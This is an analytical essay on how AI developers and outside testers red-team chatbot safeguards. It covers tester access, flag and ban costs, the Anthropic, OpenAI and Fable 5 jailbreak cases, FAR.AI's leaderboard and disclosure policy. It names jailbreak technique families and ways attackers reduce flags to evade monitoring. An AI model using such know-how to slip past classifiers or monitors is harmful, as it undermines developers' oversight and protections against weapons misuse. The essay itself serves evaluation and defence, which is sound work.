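The main argument for inside access comes from cryptography. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system should not need to be secret, and should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, note that the mathematician Claude Shannon later put the idea more briefly: "The enemy knows the system being used." Cryptographers keep the key secret but assume that attackers know everything else.

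Secrecy helps to some extent. Hall and colleagues accept that flaws may be harder to find when an attacker first has to work out how the system operates. They object to relying on secrecy because it can give the defender a false sense of security. A contractor might leak the design of a chatbot's safeguards, and anyone with an account can learn something about them by sending requests and seeing which ones get through.

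Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, apply Kerckhoffs's principle to machine learning. They allow a defender to keep a small amount of information secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and attackers can't extract it by querying the system. A new random number drawn for each request can meet both conditions. Much of what AI developers withhold fails at least one of these conditions, since a safeguard's architecture may take months to replace and attackers can gradually learn what a classifier blocks by probing it repeatedly.

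Inside access can also give the developer a conservative bound. Carlini and colleagues point out that a defence that withstands fully informed attackers will also withstand less informed ones, but not the other way round. Clymer and colleagues use this reasoning in their hypothetical safety case, which assesses how well the safeguards hold up against novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. They give the red team at least as much access as those novices would have and choose testers who are more competent on average.

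Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives another reason: a bad actor might put in much more effort than the red team. The developer can compensate by telling the team exactly how the safeguards work, or by loosening the blocking thresholds so that the system is easier to attack. This seems sensible when ten testers have a month to stand in for everyone who might attack a public product over a year.

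But tests with inside information can still make safeguards look stronger than they are. If informed testers find nothing in 40 hours, a less informed specialist might still find something in a year. Testers who read the design documents can also pick up the developer's mistaken assumptions, and may then ignore a weakness that a newcomer would have tried first. The DeepMind paper recommends keeping the red team separate from the people who build the safeguards, to reduce shared blind spots.

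### Whether a weakness exists and what it costs to find

Inside access is most useful for finding out whether a weakness exists. Hall and colleagues argue that the vulnerability is the flaw in the system, not the particular attack somebody found. A flaw that a tester finds by reading the monitor's reasoning is as real as one found by guesswork, and the developer should repair it.

Tests without such help can easily miss rare flaws. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million random trials would have only about a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure. An attacker who searches deliberately may find it much sooner, and a tester who knows the design can search the same way.

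Some researchers give little weight to how long an attack takes to find. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, a 2018 study of image classifiers, says that if an attack takes one second on one defence and ten seconds on another, and the two are otherwise equally robust, the slower attack doesn't make the second defence more robust. That is right if the attacker can search unobserved, since nine extra seconds would deter nobody. It is less convincing for a hosted chatbot, where the search may take 200 hours instead of 20 and the developer can watch it.

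In Clymer and colleagues' model, the estimated risk depends directly on the time needed to evade the safeguards. The developer estimates how long novices are willing to spend on an attempt to cause harm, then works out how many would give up once the safeguards slowed them down. If most novices would stop after 100 hours and a jailbreak would take them 200, a developer that used the informed testers' time of 20 hours would greatly overestimate how many novices would succeed.

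The difficulty of finding a jailbreak offers less protection if the first person to find it shares the method. The developer therefore has good reason to fix a universal jailbreak even if an outsider would have needed months to find it. But to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, the developer also needs to estimate how long an outsider would take, and testers with inside information can't provide that estimate directly.

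### Direct attacks and attacks developed on a stand-in

*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an attacker gains from working on the target itself. The team, from FAR.AI and AISI, put Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, between an input classifier and an output classifier. They made the classifiers strict enough to refuse 15% of a set of harmless requests, which they say is too high for most applications. They tested the attacks on clearly harmful requests and counted an answer as a success only if an automated judge gave it the highest harmfulness rating.

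An existing attack that the researchers had not adapted to the pipeline never succeeded. A staged attack, which targets the layers one at a time, succeeded on 71% of requests when they developed it against the pipeline itself, and on 33% when they developed it on a stand-in with different classifiers.

If real attackers could work only on a stand-in, the direct test would have overstated their success by 38 percentage points. A developer that ran only the existing attack would have understated it by almost as much, reporting 0% instead of 33%. For the most serious kinds of misuse, understating is worse, because the developer might release a model it believes nobody can exploit.

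The 71% result required little information. The attacker saw which layer had blocked each attempt, but no scores or design documents. Claude Opus 4's API gave users this information at the time, and the researchers say attackers could infer it for GPT-5. They recommend making all refusals look alike so that attackers can't tell which layer to work on. Government testers who could read scores or a monitor's reasoning had far more information, so the experiment doesn't show how much that access helps.

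The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of information. The researchers used 507 GPU-hours to develop the direct attack and only 15 for the stand-in version, so an outsider who used more compute might have exceeded 33%. On the other hand, they chose the best stand-in attacks by testing them on the target's separate components, which a true outsider could not do. They also expect the stand-in attack to fail against output classifiers that check an answer as the model writes it, as Anthropic's do.

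The less successful attack needed only 40 queries per harmful request on the target because its developers did most of their trial and error elsewhere. McKenzie and colleagues think monitoring would therefore be less likely to catch it, an advantage that a developer would miss by comparing only the success rates.

### Why testers should report flags as well as hours

An attacker who has to search on the live system gives the developer chances to respond. OpenAI says it treats accounts it considers higher-risk more conservatively, so an attacker who has raised suspicion may face a stricter system than an exempt red team does. The attacker may also lose the account, and some attackers will give up at that point.

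Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, put this into a formula. If every query has a small basic cost and every flagged query has an additional cost, then

attacker's cost = total queries × basic cost + flagged queries × cost of a flag.

The additional burden on the attacker is high if a flag can lead to a suspension or ban. The researchers tested existing attacks on an image classifier, counting a query as flagged if the classifier still recognised what the attacker was trying to disguise. About half or more of the queries in each attack were flagged. The attack that needed the fewest queries typically took 328, 244 of which were flagged.

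Debenedetti and colleagues then redesigned the attacks and cut the number of flags by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. In one case, this required at least 350 times as many unflagged queries, which would be worthwhile only if a flag was roughly 1,000 times as bad for the attacker as an unflagged query. The best attack depends on how much a flag harms the attacker. They recommend reporting total and flagged queries separately so others can do the calculation for their own system.

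The same problem arises with today's chatbots. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* describes an automated attack that cost about $330 and 660,000 queries against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and about $210 and 800,000 queries against GPT-5's input classifier. The attack used no inside information. These prices make both safeguards look very weak, but they leave out bans and development time. AISI ran the OpenAI test on accounts that were exempt from bans, and says repeated flags would probably get a standard account banned. AISI also spent months developing the technique, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. A price based on token use, like the one in the *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), has the same gaps unless the tester adds the cost of bans and development.

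AISI's summary doesn't give the number of flags, but some invented figures show why it matters. Suppose half of the 800,000 queries against GPT-5's classifier raised a flag, OpenAI banned each account after 100 flags, and a new account cost $10. The attacker would need 4,000 accounts, costing $40,000, which is more than the novices in Clymer and colleagues' safety case could afford. If bans came only after 1,000 flags, the accounts would cost $4,000. With the flag count, readers could make this estimate for different ban rules, which they can't do from the $210 alone.

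The hours measure how long a skilled person had to search, while the flags measure how many chances the developer had to notice. Two jailbreaks might each take 30 hours to find, but if one search raised five flags and the other 50,000, the first is much more worrying. OpenAI published no flag count for AISI's later attacks, so outsiders can't judge how strongly those attacks support OpenAI's argument that it would catch a real attacker.

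Testers should also count the flags raised while developing an attack separately from those raised while using it. An attacker who develops a jailbreak on a stand-in for the target may raise few flags on the target itself until the end, and one who copies a finished jailbreak skips development. Nguyen and colleagues recommend similar records for automated attacks, including the total resources used by the time of each attempt and separate counts of calls to the target and to other models.

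Even a complete flag count may overstate how visible a real attacker would be. Testers who can't lose their accounts have little reason to avoid detection, and the redesigned image attacks show that attackers can often raise fewer flags when they try. Clymer and colleagues' scheme partly solves this by giving testers a time penalty for bans.

Readers also need to know what access the testers had. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, calls for shared terms to describe this access, namely black-box, grey-box and white-box. Broadly, black-box testers see only inputs and outputs, white-box testers can examine the whole system, and grey-box testers fall in between. These terms would help, but a list of what the testers received would be more informative, because "grey-box" could cover both a tester who knows which layer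 blocked a request and one who has read the entire policy.

### When both biases affect the same test

A developer can fix the flaws that red teamers report without giving them inside access, or give them access without acting on their findings before robustness is measured. The table shows how each combination affects measured robustness, assuming that the red teamers are otherwise as skilled and persistent as real attackers, and that the test after a fix favours the kinds of attack the developer already knows about.

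| | Attackers have no inside access | Attackers have inside access |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer does not know the findings** | No bias from either source | Safeguard looks weaker than it is |
| **Developer knows the findings and has made repairs** | Safeguard looks stronger than it is, unless the repairs work equally well on unreported attacks | Safeguard may look weaker, stronger or about right |

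The exchange between OpenAI and AISI belongs in the bottom right-hand cell. The two biases there work in opposite directions, but they don't necessarily cancel because they can differ in size. In the earlier illustration with four attack families, outsiders succeeded 21% of the time after a narrow repair, and the returning red team succeeded 5.8% of the time. If inside access had doubled the red team's success rate with every family, the test would have measured 11.6%, and the safeguard would still have looked much stronger than it was. After the broader repair, the same access would have raised the red team's rate from 2.8% to 5.6%, very close to the outsiders' 6%. The developer can't tell which of these cases it is in without knowing how well the repair works on unreported attacks.

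Inside access can also change the bias that comes from sharing findings. Testers who know what the developer has repaired may spend more time on other attack families, which makes the test a better check on the repair. But if they trust an inaccurate design document, they may neglect those families.

Even if the two biases cancelled on average, the result would be wrong for some attackers. After the narrow repair, an outsider who has found a working method from family C still succeeds 40% of the time, regardless of the red team's overall success rate.

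## How have safeguards fared when attacked again after testing and repair?

A developer often can't tell from its own test whether it has overestimated or underestimated how robust its safeguards are. It learns more when people attack the safeguards again after it has reported a good result or made repairs. Three cases from 2025 and 2026 are documented well enough to examine: a public challenge to Anthropic's classifiers, AISI's tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and its successor, and the launch of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

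If attackers do better the second time, the first test may have overstated how robust the safeguards were. It is also possible that more people took part, that they used new techniques, that the developer changed the system between the tests, or that the tests defined success differently.

### Anthropic's public challenge in February 2025

In Anthropic's two-month bounty, nobody found a universal jailbreak that got the prototype to answer all ten forbidden questions. Anthropic announced this result on 3 February 2025 and opened a week-long public challenge the same day. Participants tried to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet, protected by Anthropic's classifiers, to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, one per level. An automated grader passed an answer if it shared enough detail with one from an unguarded model.

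Anthropic's jailbreak challenge had no prize at first, but on 5 February the company added two. *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, by HackerOne, which ran the earlier bounty, gives the terms. The first person to pass all eight levels with different jailbreaks would get $10,000, and the first to pass them all with a single universal jailbreak would get $20,000.

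Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Sharma and colleagues judged that one of the four had a universal jailbreak. Another came close, but had to feed the model parts of the answer to the last question and substantially change the method for some of the other questions. The remaining two got detailed answers to all eight questions with methods that didn't qualify as universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

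| | Bounty on the prototype | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two months | Seven days |
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours | 3,700 hours |
| Questions | Ten, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | Usually one retry, after learning which answers had passed | Automated grading during the attack |
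| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, and one borderline case |

The number of attackers doesn't explain much of the difference. The challenge had nearly twice as many participants as the bounty, but they spent fewer hours in total, about 11 each compared with 26. The count of 339 challenge participants may also leave some people out, because Anthropic's chart gives the same number for those who passed the first level. An open challenge could still attract a skilled person whom the bounty had missed. For the bounty, Anthropic had chosen 405 people from 800 applicants, based on their experience, available time and ethical judgement.

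The difference could also be due to chance, so one jailbreak against none is weak evidence that the second system was easier to break. If both systems were equally hard to break per hour of effort, and attackers found one universal jailbreak across the two tests, there would be a 44% chance of it turning up in the challenge, which accounted for 44% of the hours. If we also count the borderline case, the chance that both would turn up in the challenge is about 19%.

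New techniques are an unlikely explanation. The most successful methods in the challenge were ciphers and encodings, role-play, harmless substitutes for incriminating words, and prompt injection. Sharma and colleagues had already seen encodings, role-play and prompt injection in the bounty, though the highest-scoring reports there mostly exploited the grading. Similar techniques may have worked better in the challenge because the system or the conditions were different.

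The system had probably changed a good deal. The prototype refused too much ordinary traffic for a commercial product, and Anthropic had since built a low-refusal version focused on chemical weapons. Anthropic didn't say outright which version it used in the challenge, but the questions were about chemical weapons and it wanted to test the system before putting it into production, which suggest the low-refusal version. If so, attackers had much more room to disguise a harmful request as an innocent one.

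The participants also had two advantages over real attackers, which made the safeguards look weaker than they would be in deployment. They learned from the automated grader whether an answer was good enough, while a criminal would have to try following the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could investigate people who repeatedly set them off and fix weaknesses as they appeared.

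Grading errors mattered much less. The grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for the fourth question, but most participants ran it again. Anthropic estimates that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome with a better grader. It also regraded the work of the two people who passed seven levels but not the eighth.

The changed system and the extra feedback seem the most likely reasons that the results of the two human tests differed. There is better evidence that the automated test described earlier overstated robustness. In that test, the low-refusal version blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, some of which Anthropic had designed to get past classifiers. No single transformation of the prompts got answers to all ten questions, and Sharma and colleagues took this to suggest that the classifiers also protected against universal jailbreaks. If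 the challenge used these classifiers, outsiders disproved that within a week. The automated test used fixed attacks that covered many known methods, but people in the challenge could adjust their attacks until something worked.

Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, objected during the challenge that Anthropic was asking only for universal jailbreaks. He argued that a method that worked on some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks because a weapons project has many steps. In a simplified model, they gave an attacker a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps were independent, the chance of ten detailed answers in a row would be about 0.6%.

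That is a fair reason to treat universal jailbreaks as the most serious threat, but Willison has a point about measurement, since a headline about them leaves out partial successes. The challenge's levels were more informative about these because they recorded how far people got.

### GPT-5.5 and a repair nobody outside could confirm

With GPT-5.5 the order was reversed. AISI broke the safeguards before release, and what remains uncertain is how much OpenAI's repairs achieved.

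The product had the same general arrangement of safeguards as ChatGPT agent, with added protections against large-scale automated searches for software vulnerabilities and against chaining exploits. OpenAI had reason to be careful because, in a separate capability test by AISI, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. AISI estimated that the attack would take an expert 20 hours. Two earlier OpenAI models had never completed it.

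According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (23 April 2026), AISI's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for cyber misuse. It obtained forbidden content for every malicious query OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model used software tools. OpenAI then made several updates to the safeguards, but AISI could not verify that the final safeguards worked because the version it received had a configuration problem.

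The failed check doesn't show that the repair failed. OpenAI knew about the attack and had changed the system in response, so at least the original version of the attack quite likely no longer worked. But OpenAI's statement that it made updates isn't evidence that they worked. The six-hour figure applies to the system before those updates, and there is no matching figure for the released system.

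When a repair hasn't been confirmed, the old attack might still work. If it doesn't, a slightly altered one might, and an expert might need six hours or sixty to find an entirely different one. If AISI had rerun the old attack, it would have learned only whether that attack still worked.

OpenAI doesn't say whether the configuration fault in AISI's copy of GPT-5.5 also affected the version that customers used. The question matters because AISI had already found configuration faults at OpenAI in 2025 that a better classifier would not have fixed. The new fault may well have been confined to the test version, in which case it delayed the check without putting anybody at risk.

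OpenAI did have other evidence about the final version from external red teams, which had run their own campaigns against the cyber safeguards. Later configurations did better against strategies these teams had used before, and OpenAI says the final one blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from those campaigns. This suggests that the released safeguards worked, at least against attacks OpenAI knew about. But this was a regression test on a different set of attacks, so it doesn't show whether AISI's jailbreak still worked.

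### What AISI found in GPT-5.6

Tests of the next model give some indirect evidence about the repairs. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) describes several rounds in which AISI reported jailbreaks and OpenAI improved the system. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. They also seemed to leave its abilities intact on public cybersecurity tests, unlike the attacks that sharply reduced Claude Opus 4's science scores.

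By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported, but AISI expected further red teaming to find similar ones, and OpenAI published that expectation. This suggests that the repairs up to that point had blocked individual jailbreaks without making it much harder for AISI to find others.

Weaker safeguards probably don't explain these breaks. OpenAI says the safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful cyber activity than those of earlier models. They also included new classifiers that read the model's internal activity and could pause an answer while another system checked it. But the product had changed so much since GPT-5.5 that we can't tell from the later breaks whether the April repairs had worked.

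AISI's access more plausibly explains the short times. As in 2025, its testers could read the monitor's reasoning and the policy, and they saw the classifiers' labels during testing. AISI's staff had also been attacking OpenAI's safeguards for more than a year. The weaknesses were real, but the times are therefore a poor guide to how long an ordinary criminal would need.

Cyber misuse may also be harder to block than biological misuse, because security staff and attackers ask for many of the same things. On deliberately difficult examples, OpenAI's monitoring system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases but only 80.6% of high-risk cyber cases. The biology and cyber cases may not be equally difficult, but the figures are consistent with AISI's success in cyber.

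OpenAI's own search for jailbreaks gave a much more favourable result. The company spent over 700,000 GPU-hours on automated methods, then tested the best resulting universal jailbreak on CyberGym, a collection of tasks involving software vulnerabilities. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of the tasks, close to its 83.6% without a jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks, which fell to 0% after repairs.

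OpenAI also says it had dealt with every finding from four private red-teaming organisations before launch. At launch, it reported a 0% success rate for the best attack from its own search, while AISI expected to find more jailbreaks like those it had already reported. Both can be true because OpenAI had used that attack to guide its repairs, whereas AISI was judging what a new search would find. A reader who saw only the 0% figure would have greatly overestimated the system's robustness.

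### Claude Fable 5 before and after launch

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The same model powered Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. The difference in risk between the two products therefore depended almost entirely on Fable 5's safeguards.

Anthropic had tested its classifiers internally and then run an external bug bounty. It said participants had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. The public challenge of 2025 produced one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. Assuming that jailbreaks turn up at random at a constant rate, participants would have had a 76% chance of finding none in 1,000 hours even if Fable 5 had been as easy to break as the system in that challenge. The bounty could therefore rule out a system that a typical participant would break in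 a few dozen hours, but not one as weak as the system in the challenge.

We also can't compare the 1,000 hours on Fable 5 with AISI's six hours on GPT-5.5 and conclude that Fable 5 was more than a hundred times harder to break. AISI's experts had extensive inside access, while bounty participants vary widely in skill, and the two groups attacked different safeguards with different questions.

Claims of a jailbreak appeared on social media within days of the launch. The best known came from Pliny, a jailbreaker who had published methods against many other models. Anthropic replied that the demonstration did not bypass its safety classifiers, according to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5*. The company also said it had found no evidence that anyone had bypassed its strongest safeguards to produce truly dangerous content, according to VPN Central's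 *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*.

Both sides may be describing the same event accurately. A user can get past the main model's refusal without defeating the separate classifier that checks for the most harmful content. A screenshot of the result may look alarming but contain nothing the classifier was meant to stop. To show that the method did more than this, someone would have to reproduce it on the full product and compare the answers with an unguarded model's. Without such a test, the claim is not evidence of a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic's denial is an unverified statement from an interested party.

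### Amazon's report and the export controls

In separate work, researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After the US government learned of their report, it applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June. The controls required Anthropic to deny access to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

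At that point, according to VPN Central, Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a possible narrow jailbreak. By the time the government lifted the controls on 30 June, the company had spent two weeks reviewing the report with officials and Amazon. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) accepts that the method got past a safeguard but argues that it did little harm.

The argument depends on how Anthropic sets its classifiers, which block clearly harmful requests and, as a precaution, many that are probably innocent. Anthropic calls this extra blocking a safety margin and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In its terms, a minor jailbreak gets through only requests that fall within this margin or slightly beyond it. A narrow harmful jailbreak obtains one specific kind of dangerous help, while a universal one obtains a whole range. Anthropic classed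 every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by 30 June as minor and said nobody had yet discovered a universal one.

To support this, the company gave the same tasks to other models. It found that several less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. If these findings are right, an attacker gained almost nothing by using Amazon's method on Fable 5, because cheaper models could have done the same work.

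That is good evidence about the harm, but it doesn't show whether the safeguard worked. Fable 5 gave an answer that Anthropic had set the classifiers to block, and outsiders found how to get it within three days of launch. The exploit code is also harder to dismiss than the list of vulnerabilities. In a fuller description of the classifiers, Anthropic classes finding vulnerabilities as low-risk when other models can already find them. It classes exploit development as high-risk, which the classifiers should block, and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. By that description, the demonstration looks like a small failure in an important area, with little practical effect.

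The bounty and the Amazon report don't contradict each other, because Anthropic reported the bounty's result in terms of universal jailbreaks, while Amazon's researchers found a narrow method. This difference explains the apparent gap better than inflated results would. We don't know whether bounty participants had already found similar narrow methods. If they had, Anthropic would have known about this kind of weakness before launch, and the headline result would not have revealed it.

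### What the repair showed

Anthropic trained a new classifier and says it blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, the model may provide information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the product notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8.

This repair is better documented than the one for GPT-5.5 because there is a success rate for the old attack. But that rate covers only "the specific technique", and Anthropic gives no figure for altered versions or for the time anyone needed to find a new method. Some of the improvement also came from making the classifier stricter. The new version flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and without knowing how many more, we can't tell how precisely it recognises Amazon's technique.

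Anthropic adds that researchers at CAISI tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". An outside test of both versions is useful evidence, but Anthropic only summarizes CAISI's view and doesn't report the hours spent, the success rates or the attacks used. The government's decision to lift the controls doesn't settle the matter either, because officials may have accepted that the original finding was minor, or they may have thought it serious and been satisfied with the repair.

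No universal jailbreak was known on 30 June, but this is also weaker evidence of robustness than it appears, because the public had been able to use Fable 5 for only about three days before the suspension. In the 2025 challenge, nobody passed all eight levels until the sixth day, when prizes had been on offer for several days. Expert researchers kept attacking Fable 5 after launch, and their failure to find a universal jailbreak is some evidence, but Anthropic doesn't say how many researchers took part or how long they spent.

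Access returned on 1 July, and Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne for reports of further cyber jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* describes a later biology classifier that triggers on far fewer harmless requests than the one at launch. This helps biologists, but a less cautious classifier may also be easier to bypass, so the bounty's 1,000 hours of testing don't establish how robust the later one is.

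## What changes when attacks are shared beyond one developer and one tester?

Most of the exchanges described so far were between one developer and one group of testers. But a jailbreak can work on several companies' models, so an attack that one developer has blocked may still work on another developer's model.

Suppose a tester finds a universal jailbreak that works on models from three companies. The first company could repair its safeguards in two days, the second would need three weeks, and the third doesn't respond to such reports. If the tester tells only the first company, the other two companies' models stay vulnerable to anyone else who finds the method. If the tester publishes it immediately, all three companies learn about it, but so do attackers. If the tester reports it privately to all three and publishes after 30 days, the first two have time to make repairs, but the third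 company's model is still exposed.

If all three companies have trained their classifiers on the shared attacks, a later test made up of those attacks could also inflate every company's score.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026 FAR.AI, which had tested ChatGPT agent a year earlier, compared four companies' safeguards in its *AI Security Leaderboard* report. The team built its attacks from 67 techniques, most of them adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these techniques, 23 carry the harmful request, and the rest strengthen it, disguise it or follow up on the model's first answer. They can be combined in more than 100 million ways. FAR.AI tried 1,000 random combinations on each model and another 500 put together by an experienced red teamer.

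The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and explosive threats, plus cyberattacks. To save money, the team first tried each combination on eight requests per domain. If it succeeded on at least half, the team tried it on 24 more. If it again succeeded on at least half, they tried it on the full set of 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set in at least one domain.

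| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated above $14,200 |

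The red teamer's experience made a large difference. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. Across Grok and Gemini, the expert combinations did best in the same domains as the random ones, so FAR.AI concludes that expertise mostly made existing weak points easier to exploit.

FAR.AI calculated the $58 and $278 averages by dividing its spending by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. They assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, and the cost varies a lot with the attacker's method. For cyberattacks on Grok 4.5, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives an average of $24. In the full report, an attacker who screens combinations cheaply and then confirms the promising ones on about 100 requests would spend an estimated $206, while one who runs the full check on every combination would spend $954.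 The order of the models stayed the same under all the settings FAR.AI tried.

The $14,200 figure is a lower bound. FAR.AI calculated it for the attacker who screens first, so it isn't directly comparable to the $58 average, which was calculated differently. By the same method as the $14,200 figure, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 on Grok and $307 to $581 on Gemini, depending on the domain. The $14,200 figure is still at least 24 times as high as these costs.

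Those ranges leave out biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak on any of the four models. FAR.AI gives all four the same $14,200 bound, which reflects how much FAR.AI searched and can't be used to estimate how much more an attacker would need to spend. FAR.AI also claims in its announcement that $58 was enough to extract harmful information from Grok in every domain. The full report doesn't support this, since even the expert combinations produced no universal biology jailbreak on Grok 4.5.

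### Why failing is stronger evidence than passing

If a model fails this test, its safeguards have a weakness that attackers can exploit with mostly public techniques. Grading errors are unlikely to explain hundreds of universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI's staff checked 600 responses by hand and found that the automated judges had counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones, so the true number of jailbreaks may be higher.

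A safeguard's failure doesn't show how much harm the resulting answers could do. FAR.AI checked whether the answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were accurate. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind told WIRED that the results are not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety, because some jailbreaks are more severe than others. His point about harm is fair, but the safeguards still let through requests they should have blocked.

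FAR.AI turned the test into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a model must resist known or easily found combinations of these techniques when an attacker seeks help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The standard requires only defences that other developers already use and have described publicly, so a model that fails lacks protection its developer could have provided. Meeting the standard does not guarantee that a model is secure.

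One reason is that FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, which would have been too expensive to run on this scale. Another is that it tried only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), which would mean 300,000 universal jailbreaks among 100 million combinations.

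Passing a red-teaming test can be weak evidence of robustness. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted all 1,500 of FAR.AI's combinations, but AISI, which had inside access and used adaptive attacks, had found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch.

The two models that passed come from OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies with the best-documented exchanges with government testers. This is what we'd expect if those exchanges helped. But both companies have also spent more than a year building layered defences, and FAR.AI had no comparison to separate the two effects. A test that mostly uses public techniques also favours developers that have worked hardest on known attacks.

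### When every developer can prepare

Before publication, FAR.AI sent the companies an unredacted version of its report, which gave them a chance to fix the weaknesses. A good score in a later round may therefore partly reflect fixes aimed at this test.

Developers already patch attack prompts that circulate widely. FAR.AI therefore expected the exact prompts to work less well, so it rewrote the techniques it collected.

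Progress was uneven between two versions of Grok. The expert combinations included ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, they included about as many for Grok 4.5 as for Grok 4.3, or more. A narrow fix could produce this pattern, but FAR.AI's findings probably didn't prompt it, because the team tested the two versions only two weeks apart.

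FAR.AI withheld some attacks and plans to update its standard as methods change. Its software can also generate new combinations, which makes the standard harder to pass by memorising prompts, but a developer can still prepare for the 67 techniques.

Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests AI systems, faces the same difficulty on a larger scale. It runs jailbreak and prompt-injection contests for more than 23,000 red teamers and builds benchmarks from what they find. On 1 December it launched a public tracker with 17 benchmarks covering misuse and other risks. It says AI companies increasingly use its benchmarks, which makes their models easier to compare. But if developers train on those benchmarks, their scores may overstate how well their models resist new attacks.

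### How outsiders report a jailbreak

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that an outside researcher who finds a jailbreak may have nowhere safe to report it. Both have a stake in the question, since Gleave heads FAR.AI and Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself.

OpenAI and Anthropic offer bug bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each company chooses which researchers may take part, requires them to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and grades their findings against a rubric they can't see. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to disclose jailbreaks without its consent, even after they have been repaired. It is unclear whether a researcher who has signed may warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

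Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability reporting programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI evidence of a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply.

Google says disclosure programmes are the wrong solution because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. It relies on feedback tools inside its products, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that these tools had no place to describe a jailbreak method. They reply to Google that a developer can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Peng and colleagues' repair experiment supports this for variants of a known strategy, so reporting a jailbreak could be useful even if a complete solution takes years.

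Non-disclosure agreements have a legitimate purpose, because publishing a working jailbreak before the developer fixes it would help attackers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret. But they want researchers to be able to tell governments and other affected companies about a jailbreak, and to describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed it or had reasonable time to do so.

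Anthropic's cyber programme, which it opened after the Fable 5 suspension, already comes close to this. Anyone can submit a finding without signing an agreement, publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other companies. The programme doesn't pay for findings, though, and covers only cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

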